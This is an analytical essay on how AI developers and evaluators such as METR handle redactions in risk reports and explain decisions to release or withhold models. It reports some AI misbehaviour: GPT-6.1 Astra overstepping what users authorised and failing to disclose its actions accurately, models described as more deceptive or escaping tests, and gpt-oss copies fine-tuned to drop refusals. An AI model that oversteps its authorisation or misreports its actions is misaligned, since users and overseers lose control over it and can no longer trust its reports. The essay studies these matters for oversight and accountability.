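English law distinguishes between withholding evidence from the public and withholding it from a party. In *Bank Mellat*, Lord Neuberger contrasted a closed hearing with a private one, which excludes the public and the press but lets both parties hear everything. Courts sometimes sit in private to protect children or valuable commercial secrets. He considered closed hearings "even more offensive to fundamental principle", because a private hearing does not in itself put either party at a disadvantage. Most of a panel's sessions would be private in this sense. A developer that had seen all the evidence could not complain, as the bank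 could, that it did not know the case against it.

There would be exceptions. A panel might compare the model with a rival's unreleased one, rely on intelligence about people who want to misuse such models, or keep some test questions secret so that the developer could not train the model to answer them. The developer would then be in much the same position as the bank, and Lord Phillips's standard would suit the case well. Under that standard, the panel could withhold the questions but would have to tell the developer enough about the failure for it to challenge the result.

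The public needs something different from a gist, which serves a party that has to answer allegations and usually knows a good deal about its own conduct. Members of the public want to judge whether the panel decided well, and they start with much less knowledge, so a gist that gave the developer everything it needed might mean very little to them. The panel can't solve this just by adding detail, because anyone who wants to misuse the model can read the public version too.

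The public would also have no one to represent it when a panel and a developer discuss a dangerous test result in private. Both may be content to keep the result secret, the panel because disclosure is risky and the developer because the result is embarrassing. In *Bank Mellat*, the bank was excluded from the closed hearing, but special advocates were there to argue on its behalf. A panel could similarly have a cleared lawyer or scientist argue for publication. Unlike the special advocates, that person would not represent the party under scrutiny, and would often have to argue against it.

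## Outside checks on redactions in AI risk reports

A special advocate who thinks the government is hiding too much can tell the judge only in private. The AI company Anthropic has tried a check whose results the public can read. It writes *risk reports*, in which it argues how much danger its models pose. It lets METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an outside non-profit evaluator, read the full text and comment publicly on what the company cut. METR has also reviewed OpenAI's tests for an open-weight release.

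METR's comments are examples of attestation in practice. The early ones were mostly reassuring, but in November 2026 METR announced that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

### The pilot report of 2025

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They wrote it as practice for duties Anthropic might later have under its own safety policy.

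Anthropic gave METR the full draft that August, along with its proposed cuts and the replacement text. It asked METR to comment publicly on both the argument and the cuts, as long as METR revealed nothing confidential. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applied four criteria to the cuts:

- *Scope:* what kind of material Anthropic removed, and how much.
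- *Justification:* whether METR agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public.
- *Balance:* whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- *Materiality:* whether any of the cuts mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions relatively small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filtered training data and trained its models, how one generation of models differed from the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this to give the public some assurance that the rest of the text was intact. Readers need that assurance from someone who has seen both versions, because they can't tell on their own whether an unmarked sentence was softened. The public version of the spent fuel study came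 with no such outside assurance.

Anthropic gave two reasons for its cuts, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that everything Anthropic had removed fell under one or the other. But it discussed only the commercial reason, explaining that the details would plausibly help competitors and weighing Anthropic's commercial interest against transparency. Readers of the review therefore can't tell how much Anthropic removed for each reason.

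The most useful part of the review concerned materiality. Anthropic had to show that Claude Opus 4, the main model in the report, was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor Claude Sonnet 3.7, and that the later Opus 4.1 was not dramatically more capable than Opus 4. Some of its evidence was in the redacted passages, so METR asked it to add a summary. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 and an estimate of the growth in "effective compute" (the amount of computation that would have produced the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms). METR thought the estimate and details should stay secret.

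This is a very thin gist, since it describes the kind of evidence but not what it showed. But METR also wrote that these were the only cuts material to its assessment, and that it had relied on redacted information in agreeing that the report's conclusion held for Opus 4.1. Readers therefore know which conclusion they must take on trust, which is what Lord Neuberger wanted from an open judgment. Read strictly, METR's fourth criterion does not require that disclosure, because it covers only cuts that bear on a disagreement, and here the redacted evidence had helped persuade METR to agree.

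METR added that it could not directly verify the compute estimates. It could confirm only that Anthropic had supplied them and that they mattered.

### Checking the labels

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time Anthropic made five redactions and gave a reason for each in a footnote. It cited "intellectual property protection" for four and "public safety reasons" for one.

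METR accepted the labels but commented on two of them. It noted that one of the four passages contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. It would have preferred the label "public safety and operational security reasons" for the passage cut on grounds of public safety. These are small corrections, but readers use the labels to work out who the secrecy protects, and only someone who had read the passages could have corrected them.

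METR thought that disclosing any of the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and wouldn't greatly improve the public's understanding of the risk. It also thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside. METR did not say which one, so outsiders know about the disagreement but can't press the company on it.

Anthropic also kept much information out of the report without redacting it. It privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR, which did not review whether the answers belonged in the public version. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic needed to analyse why the new model refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier ones, and it withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause privately. The public knows that METR found the explanation satisfactory but not what it was, and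 no footnote marks the omission because the explanation was never in the report.

METR reduced this problem by publishing separate reviews of the February draft and the revised March version. It recommended that people read the review of the February draft, because that review covered the report as METR had first received it. The later review lists the two significant and six minor objections that METR dropped after Anthropic revised the report. If METR had published only its final opinion, readers would have thought better of the original report than METR did.

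### Redacted reasoning and thin reasoning

In its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. However, METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish this.

There were no specific redactions for METR to comment on. Anthropic relied heavily on internal tests, its own tracking of whether research was speeding up, and a staff survey, and the report summarised the results without including the underlying material. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left that material out.

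The main evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who thought the chance was 1 percent and one who thought it was 45 percent would have given the same answer, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low.

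Five employees at first gave a higher answer. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

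An argument can look weak to the public because good evidence for it has been withheld (*redacted reasoning*) or because it is weak even to someone who has seen everything (*thin reasoning*). Restoring the missing passages would fix only the first problem. METR could tell the two apart because it had read unpublished material. The survey questions made the evidence look worse, since the title and opening lines told employees that the company would use their answers to decide whether the model had reached a particular danger threshold. METR thought this might encourage employees to understate the model's abilities.

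Some of the other private material was evidence of a lower risk, so Anthropic could have strengthened its case somewhat by publishing more. But METR still needed evidence from outside the company before it could agree that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the lack of any credible report, after months of use, that the model was automating a dangerous science.

METR found this weakness because it assessed the report's argument as well as its redactions. The four redaction criteria could not have exposed it, since a report with poor evidence and no redactions would satisfy all of them. If METR had attested only to the redactions, it might have reassured readers about a report that didn't prove its case.

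Publishing the wording of a staff survey also poses little hazard. If Anthropic had published the questions, survey researchers with no access to its secrets could have found most of the same faults.

### One sentence about four companies

That same month METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI systems working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they could not make such an operation very hard to stop. Each company had given METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose.

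METR addressed redaction in one sentence at the top of its report, stating that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. A reader might take this to mean that the companies had removed very little.

According to a footnote, however, the companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it called "a subjective judgment call". It acknowledged that the companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it had not mentioned these removals elsewhere.

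METR's sentence therefore covers only materiality, not how much the companies removed, why they removed it, or whether METR thought the removals reasonable. A detail that made no difference to METR's conclusion about all four companies might also matter a great deal to someone deciding which of them to trust. METR tried not to invite prominent comparisons between the companies.

Any company could also withdraw for any reason, without public notice, until it had approved the use of its non-public information, so outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. There is no evidence that one did, but a company with alarming results would have had the strongest reason to withdraw, and those that stayed may therefore have looked better than the industry as a whole.

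METR did gain some independence. Anthropic had held a veto over its earlier reviews, but none of the four companies had a right to approve this report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR reached its own conclusions, but the companies still decided which of their secrets it could use as support.

METR openly acknowledged that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies. This was one reason it had offered them a silent exit, and it also made METR less willing to contest redactions. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. A careful author would omit such claims, but readers can't tell whether METR would have been as strict with flattering ones. METR stood by its conclusions but warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

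A commenter on the online summary thought the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation. That seems right for a voluntary scheme, at least when the company has no legal duty to justify its redactions.

### When most of the evidence went missing

In October 2026 Anthropic offered METR better terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They could publish without prior approval, and Anthropic could redact only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

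METR's next two publications on Anthropic came out of earlier arrangements. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, and had redacted nothing. They had based the review solely on the internal version of the risk report, so they had few secrets beyond those in that report to reveal, which makes the lack of redactions less impressive.

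METR had much deeper access for an assessment published on 5 November. Over about 11 weeks, it studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

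METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a much less reassuring statement about redactions than the earlier ones. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR listed in a table the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

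*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, on uncutnews.ch, reprints in German a passage in which METR conceded that the public could not easily assess the evidence or reach its own conclusions. People would have to rely on METR's judgement, it said, far more than was ideal for such important questions.

One gap was in the reasoning behind METR's conclusion that it had seen no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. The commentator Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. An outside researcher who suspected that a shortage of computing power, for instance, would slow progress could not check how METR had dealt with that possibility.

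Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the exact causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive. He also argued that publishing them could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

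The drug company that complained to the FDA about a similar "roadmap" was defending a trade secret. McCandlish claimed that the same facts were both a trade secret and a hazard. He may be right, since faster progress at several companies would leave less time to deal with the dangers. But an AI company could say this about almost any technique that gives it an advantage, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Without the redacted text, outsiders can't judge how much of it would have helped other developers.

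METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

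According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

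The public wording wasn't false, since it matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it would have led readers to think the company was more confident, and further from the threshold, than it was. The summary left out the qualification, as Diaz's letter about the spent fuel study had, but this time an outsider who had read the full version could point out the omission.

### What an attestation proves

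An attestation is most convincing when the reviewer only has to compare two texts. METR could determine whether Anthropic had marked its cuts, labelled them accurately and summarised the private evidence fairly. Outsiders without METR's access could not have done this, and METR found faults. A mistaken attestation of this kind is also unlikely to stand for long, because many Anthropic employees can read both versions.

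A reviewer is less able to vouch for the hidden evidence. For the 2025 review, METR gave Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, then sought interviews with employees who had not seen the answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it finished. When METR asked for more detail about one of the company's answers, on how it had trained its models, the answer turned out to be doubtful, and Anthropic revised parts of its report. METR's questions improved the report, but a company can still give a reviewer wrong information without meaning to.

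Whether a redaction strikes the right balance is a judgment call that depends on expertise. In its May review, METR said it lacked expertise in fields such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Its staff can judge whether a training method would help a rival AI company, but they may be the wrong people to judge whether a test result would help someone make a weapon. A release panel would therefore need different reviewers for different redactions.

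The reviewer's dependence on the company affects these judgements of balance most. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, and according to METR's *Updates* it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it depends on AI companies for access to their models and data, which they can refuse next time. They have also had considerable power over what it published:

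| METR's publication | What a company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October 2025 | Check the text for confidential information | Anthropic changed nothing |
| METR, March 2026 | Redact or veto | METR reworded one minor point to reveal less |
| METR, May 2026 | Redact or veto | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| METR, May 2026 | Withdraw silently, or remove its non-public information | Companies removed some supporting details |
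| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Redact or veto | Anthropic redacted nothing; METR made minor changes after its comments |
| METR, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |

A veto can mislead the public even if the company never uses it. People see only the reviews that the company allowed, so they can't tell whether a run of favourable ones means that the reports were good or that the company blocked unfavourable reviews. For the March and May reviews, Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so journalists could have asked why if one had never appeared. The four-company report lacked this protection because companies could leave it silently.

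METR's November statement is the best evidence that its attestations are meaningful, because in it METR told the public that the redactions had removed much of what mattered and made its conclusions hard to check. Anthropic let METR publish that criticism but kept the redactions. Unlike Serbia's Information Commissioner, METR could not order anyone to disclose the redacted material.

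## How AI developers have explained release decisions

A developer that has assessed a model's risks, as Anthropic does in its risk reports, still has to decide whether to release it. Developers' explanations of these decisions have ranged from a document of more than 30 pages to two sentences sent to a journalist. They are the closest published equivalent so far to a release panel's rulings, although developers, unlike a panel, are judging their own products.

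### Why OpenAI released gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. It explained the release in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and in a research paper on what someone intent on misuse could do with the larger model.

Developers of other open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated the danger by reporting how often the model refused harmful requests. OpenAI's paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that this method tests the model as released, but anyone with the weights can train it further until it stops refusing.

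OpenAI asked whether a skilled attacker could train gpt-oss-120b to reach what the company calls "High" capability, either in biology and chemistry or in hacking. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological threats than they could get without it. To assess marginal risk, OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models in general.

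To answer the first question, OpenAI's researchers trained copies of the model to comply with every request and to become as good as possible at biology or hacking. They did not release the copies. They were simulating an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They compared the copies with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. In biology, they also compared them with human experts and three Chinese open models.

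In biology, the trained copy beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran separate tests. On average, the copy did about as well as o3 on these and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. On hacking tests, the copy scored below o3, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field.

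OpenAI also answered no to the second question, though the evidence was more mixed. On one biology test, even the ordinary version of gpt-oss did significantly better than every rival open model, but on most tests at least one rival came close. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available. They had not trained the rival models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and overstated how much gpt-oss would add.

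The conclusion also depended on timing, because the same model with the same scores would have been harder to approve a few months earlier. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the trained copy of gpt-oss generally stronger than R1. Two more Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI relied on them to conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the field.

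Wallace and colleagues acknowledged a more general problem with marginal risk, which is that developers could reach High through a series of open models, each only slightly more capable than the last. A panel that considered only marginal risk might approve each one, so it would also need an absolute limit.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI described its training method only in outline and explained why. The researchers recognised that the procedure might help attackers, but thought the benefits of openness were greater at this level of detail. This explanation meets Thompson's condition for keeping a secret.

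OpenAI's silence about its threshold is harder to defend. METR (2025), in a summary of its review of the tests, reported that the company had never published clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI first told METR that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them.

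This matters because the result may have been close. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The fourth, which asks for corrections to faulty laboratory procedures, therefore looked especially important, and gpt-oss also fell short of the experts on it. But in the model card, OpenAI calls the expert score of 54 percent a "consensus" baseline and also gives a median of 42 percent. Wallace and colleagues describe 54 percent as the 80th percentile of the experts. An outsider can't tell which of these numbers, if any, a model had to reach.

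A panel might hide an exact threshold to stop developers from gaming it. That reason did not apply to OpenAI, which was the developer and already knew the threshold. An attacker would also gain little from learning what score would have stopped the release.

OpenAI also explained little about how the decision-makers used the extensive evidence it published. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results contributed to the decision, but that they were not themselves making a final judgement of the risk. OpenAI reports the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion in one sentence of the model card and does not describe how the group weighed one test against another.

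### What the outside reviewers changed

Before the release, OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers read a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and could question OpenAI's researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had called urgent.

Some of the changes made the simulated attack stronger. OpenAI gave the biology copy more training on the kind of task where it was weakest, and added a test built from procedures not available online. The copy still fell short, and these changes made that finding more convincing.

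OpenAI published its reasons for declining the other three urgent recommendations:

- Reviewers wanted better supporting software for the model in all the tests. OpenAI had tried this in some of them and expected little further gain.
- One recommendation was to drop the laboratory-procedures test from the criteria because it measured real-world risk imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same safety signal.
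- Another was to show how much open models add when closed ones refuse to help. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused the harmless stand-in tasks it used, so the comparison would reveal little.

Readers can weigh these disagreements, and publishing them put nobody at risk because they concern how to test a model. The dissent over the bird flu papers was much harder to publish safely. OpenAI did not publish its reasons for not adopting the remaining eight recommendations, although it explained to METR its decisions on the ones METR had made.

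METR also corrected OpenAI's public count of adopted recommendations. METR had made 17 of the 22 recommendations, and by its account OpenAI claimed to have adopted nine of those. METR counted eight, plus a request for clear criteria for High that OpenAI had only partly addressed. OpenAI's model card says the company clarified these criteria, but METR found that it still had not published them.

OpenAI limited METR's review to improvements in the testing that could be made within 14 business days. METR did not consider whether releasing the weights was a good idea, so its review was not an approval of the release. METR was also not asked what would happen if someone with more resources than the imagined attacker, such as a biology start-up, retrained the model heavily and published the result.

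METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its summary. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the draft and published versions of the paper, because OpenAI treats drafts as confidential. The comparison concerned the missing criteria, so the public lost some evidence on the point where METR was least satisfied. METR disclosed the removal in a footnote on 23 October, eleven weeks after the weights became available to download.

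Outsiders can still check the decision in one way that METR's agreement could not restrict. Because the weights are public, a laboratory with enough money and skill can train its own version of the model and see how capable it becomes. Open release lets outsiders test a developer's reassurances, but only after it is too late to withhold the model.

Comparable explanations are hard to find for any open-weight release or refusal in 2026, whether from Meta, Mistral or a Chinese developer. A developer that releases a capable model without giving reasons still lowers the marginal risk of everyone else's next release. OpenAI, for example, justified its release partly by pointing to three Chinese models that were already public.

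### Reasons for holding a model back

OpenAI had been much more guarded about its weights in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published samples of the model's writing, but no measurement of how much the model would help a propagandist. Larger versions followed in stages. That August, two Brown University researchers published their own model of the same size as the full GPT-2. OpenAI released the full version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

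The delay gave people time to prepare, so the smooth release doesn't prove that the original worry was foolish. But OpenAI had named particular kinds of misuse, so outsiders could eventually look for them.

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that would use it to look for flaws in software, but kept it from the general public because attackers could use it to find flaws too. The model's *System Card* (2026) calls it Anthropic's most capable yet and reports "a striking leap" in test scores.

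Outsiders could not repeat those tests without access, but they can check some of the work the model was meant to do. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* credits Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for this work, with finding 10,000 critical flaws in a month. A company's own count proves little, but software maintainers can confirm that a flaw is real and can usually say so publicly once they have fixed it. Much of the evidence for a dangerous hacking ability therefore becomes safe to publish over time, which is less likely with evidence about biological weapons.

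Anthropic also published a redacted risk report on Mythos Preview, again citing misuse and commercial sensitivity as grounds for the cuts. This time Anthropic mentioned weighing the public benefit of disclosure, but only for the commercial cuts. Read literally, the misuse ground would allow Anthropic to cut a highly informative passage even if publishing it would raise the risk only very slightly.

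By June 2026 Anthropic had released a newer model in two configurations, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, citing the model's "powerful capabilities" as the reason (Anthropic, 2026). A panel that rules on open weights cannot make this compromise, so its reasons have to support a starker choice.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed another model, known only as Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and wrote that it had no current plans to release the model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it trains many exploratory models it never intends to release and that "Model 2 is one of these."

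Anthropic did not claim that Model 2 was too dangerous to release, but others suggested that reason. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), attributed the decision to concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was more careful, writing that Anthropic might have specialised the model for internal work, thought it too dangerous, or worried that releasing it would help others move faster.

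The published figures don't settle the question. Model 2 scored only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index. On a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. These scores would fit a specialised model, though Zvi suspected the index understated Model 2's capability. According to The Next Web, Anthropic had not run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2, so there may be no thorough assessment of a release for anyone to check. The sections METR reviewed concern the risk from the models Anthropic already had.

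Anthropic could have avoided much of the confusion by adding that it had made no finding about whether Model 2 was safe to release. A panel should likewise state that it has made no finding about safety when it closes a case because a developer withdraws or never applies.

OpenAI gave a more direct safety reason in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to handle complex tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, it had not accurately disclosed its actions.

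Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It had also become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early. Jain described a tension between the two, because a model that persists through obstacles may also push past its user's limits. Developers of similar systems can learn from this reasoning.

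GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the Journal's report did not identify them, so outsiders could not tell how badly the model had failed. OpenAI could have named the evaluations and published both models' scores with little risk. A model that oversteps its instructions endangers its users and third parties, but knowing how often it does so would hardly help an attacker who doesn't have the model.

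### The charge that danger claims are self-serving

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also tells customers and investors that the model is powerful. Critics made this complaint about GPT-2 and have repeated it about similar announcements since. Some suspect that companies withhold models for commercial reasons, such as the cost of running them, and describe this as caution. A company can also benefit from a model it withholds. Axios reports that Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, and quotes an analyst who thought a company that kept developing while others slowed down would probably reach human-level AI first.

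The charge of marketing fits some of these cases much better than others. The ability that made Mythos Preview dangerous was also its selling point. The charge fits GPT-6.1 Astra poorly, because OpenAI gave up a launch and announced, a day before its developer conference, that its new model was more deceptive than the old one. Still, OpenAI was under heavy criticism that month over models that had escaped their tests, so it had something to gain from appearing careful. Anthropic could easily have boasted that Model 2 was too dangerous to release, but it gave a dull explanation instead.

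A company can profit from a true claim, so Mythos Preview could be both a good advertisement and a real danger. Answering the charge that the danger was invented or exaggerated requires evidence that would probably look different if the charge were true.

Setting a threshold in advance would help, because a company could not then choose a standard to get the answer it wanted. OpenAI says it had a threshold for gpt-oss, but nobody outside the company can confirm what it was. Anthropic publishes the wording of its thresholds, but has changed it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic conceded in the same report that its models might give significant help, but concluded that they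 did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may be a better measure of danger. But Zvi expects AI companies to modify a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. If he is right, outsiders can learn little about the next decision from a published threshold.

A company's conduct out of public view is also evidence of what it believes. If Anthropic believes its models could help someone make a biological weapon, one would expect it to be careful about who can use them without safeguards. Yet from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block such help did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people, many poorly vetted, exchanged around 133 million messages with its models. Separately, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological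 filters.

These lapses look more like carelessness than insincerity. Anthropic reported both itself and says it closed the second gap the day it learned of it. Staff who reviewed the flagged conversations found no clearly concerning misuse. But when a company withholds a model from the public because it considers the model dangerous, people have reason to ask who was using it in the meantime.

If a company releases a withheld model as soon as a rival offers something similar, its reasons may be commercial, or it may care about marginal risk and have decided that the rival's release reduced the harm its own could add. To tell which, someone would have to read the company's internal records from the time of the decision, including its launch plans and the expected cost of running the model. These records contain trade secrets but probably few hazards, so an outside reader could see them in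 confidence.

Reassuring claims deserve the same suspicion. OpenAI had planned to release gpt-oss, and its own employees designed the attack, set the threshold and judged the result. METR helped strengthen the attack but never learned what score would have stopped the release.

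## What AI reporting standards and laws allow to be withheld

AI developers have mostly decided for themselves how much to explain when they release a model or hold one back. In 2025, an industry group and a team of researchers each proposed what developers should publish about tests for dangerous abilities, and California and New York passed laws that require some publication. All four let a developer leave out hazardous details, but they differ in whether anyone outside the company has to see what it left out.

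### Three tiers for biological tests

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the information from a biological safety test into three tiers. The Forum, an association of AI developers, based the scheme on discussions with experts. The scheme's general rule is that a developer should share information more widely only if it is highly confident that doing so will not create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

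Everyone can read Tier 1. Tier 2 is for "trusted networks", which can include government agencies, researchers, other AI developers and vendors. Tier 3 stays with whoever is responsible for guarding against the risk, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model helps untrained people with laboratory work. It recruits 100 people with no background in biology and gives them a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one. Half of them may use the model and the internet, and the other half only the internet. The first group scores 40 percent and the second 30 percent. The testers also discover a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's refusals. Under the Forum's scheme, the developer would divide this up roughly as follows:

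- *Tier 1:* the question it asked, the general field, the design of the trial, the participants' training, both groups' scores and the weaknesses of the study. It could add a sample task if the sample was harmless.
- *Tier 2:* the full account of who might do harm and how, the detailed method, and the analysis of where the model helped most.
- *Tier 3:* the phrasing that got past the refusals, any data used to train the model for the test, and the full set of private test materials.

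The public could tell from Tier 1 that the comparison was fair and that the model raised scores by ten points, but could not easily tell whether the harmless task was a good stand-in for the dangerous one. If it was not, the ten-point increase is little evidence of how much the model would help with the dangerous task.

The Forum does not explain how someone joins a trusted network or who decides. The plan to give approved readers the full bird flu papers failed partly over that question, although a network of a few agencies and companies would be easier to organise than one of laboratories around the world. The Forum also gives commercial reasons for some of its choices. It would keep training data in Tier 3 both because the data might help someone misuse a model and because they are proprietary. Someone who learns only that an item is in Tier 3 can't tell whether it is withheld to protect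 the public or the company.

### When the result decides what readers see

The Forum marks eight of its 18 kinds of information as "results-dependent", meaning that the right tier may change with what the test found. For example, a developer would normally name the model it tested. But if the test revealed a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk, the developer should keep the name private unless the model was already public, in which case the Forum favours naming it so that outside security experts can help reduce the danger.

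If the developer in the invented trial had found no difference between the groups, it could have published nearly everything in Tier 1. Because the model did help, the developer might leave out the sample task and describe the field only as "biology".

The Forum also suggests that a developer could share a specific weakness with a wider tier once it has fixed the fault, or after a set time such as 12 months. This works for a model on the developer's own servers. With open weights, the downloaded copies stay faulty, so a panel that adopted the 12-month limit could be telling people how to exploit them.

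The Forum reports that some experts want more published evidence for an "inability safety claim", a claim that a model can't do some dangerous thing, than for a finding that it can. They say that publishing a test that found no dangerous ability reveals less hazardous information, and that outsiders need the details to check the claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers might publish little more than the overall level of risk.

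The second reason seems better. A company that wrongly calls its model safe puts other people at risk, while one that wrongly calls it dangerous mostly hurts itself. The first reason holds only if the test was right. If testers missed an ability, they would be publishing details of a danger that the model does pose. A full description of how someone might cause harm could also help a misuser whatever this model scored, because the next model may do better.

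A panel that followed these experts would publish more about its approvals than about its refusals. This could be a problem for open weights, where approvals may already be harder than refusals to explain safely, depending on why the panel approved the release. If the panel found that the model lacked the dangerous ability, it would have few weaknesses to describe and could publish a good deal. If it approved a capable model because rival models were already just as capable, the details would concern a dangerous ability the model does have, and the experts' first reason would no longer apply.

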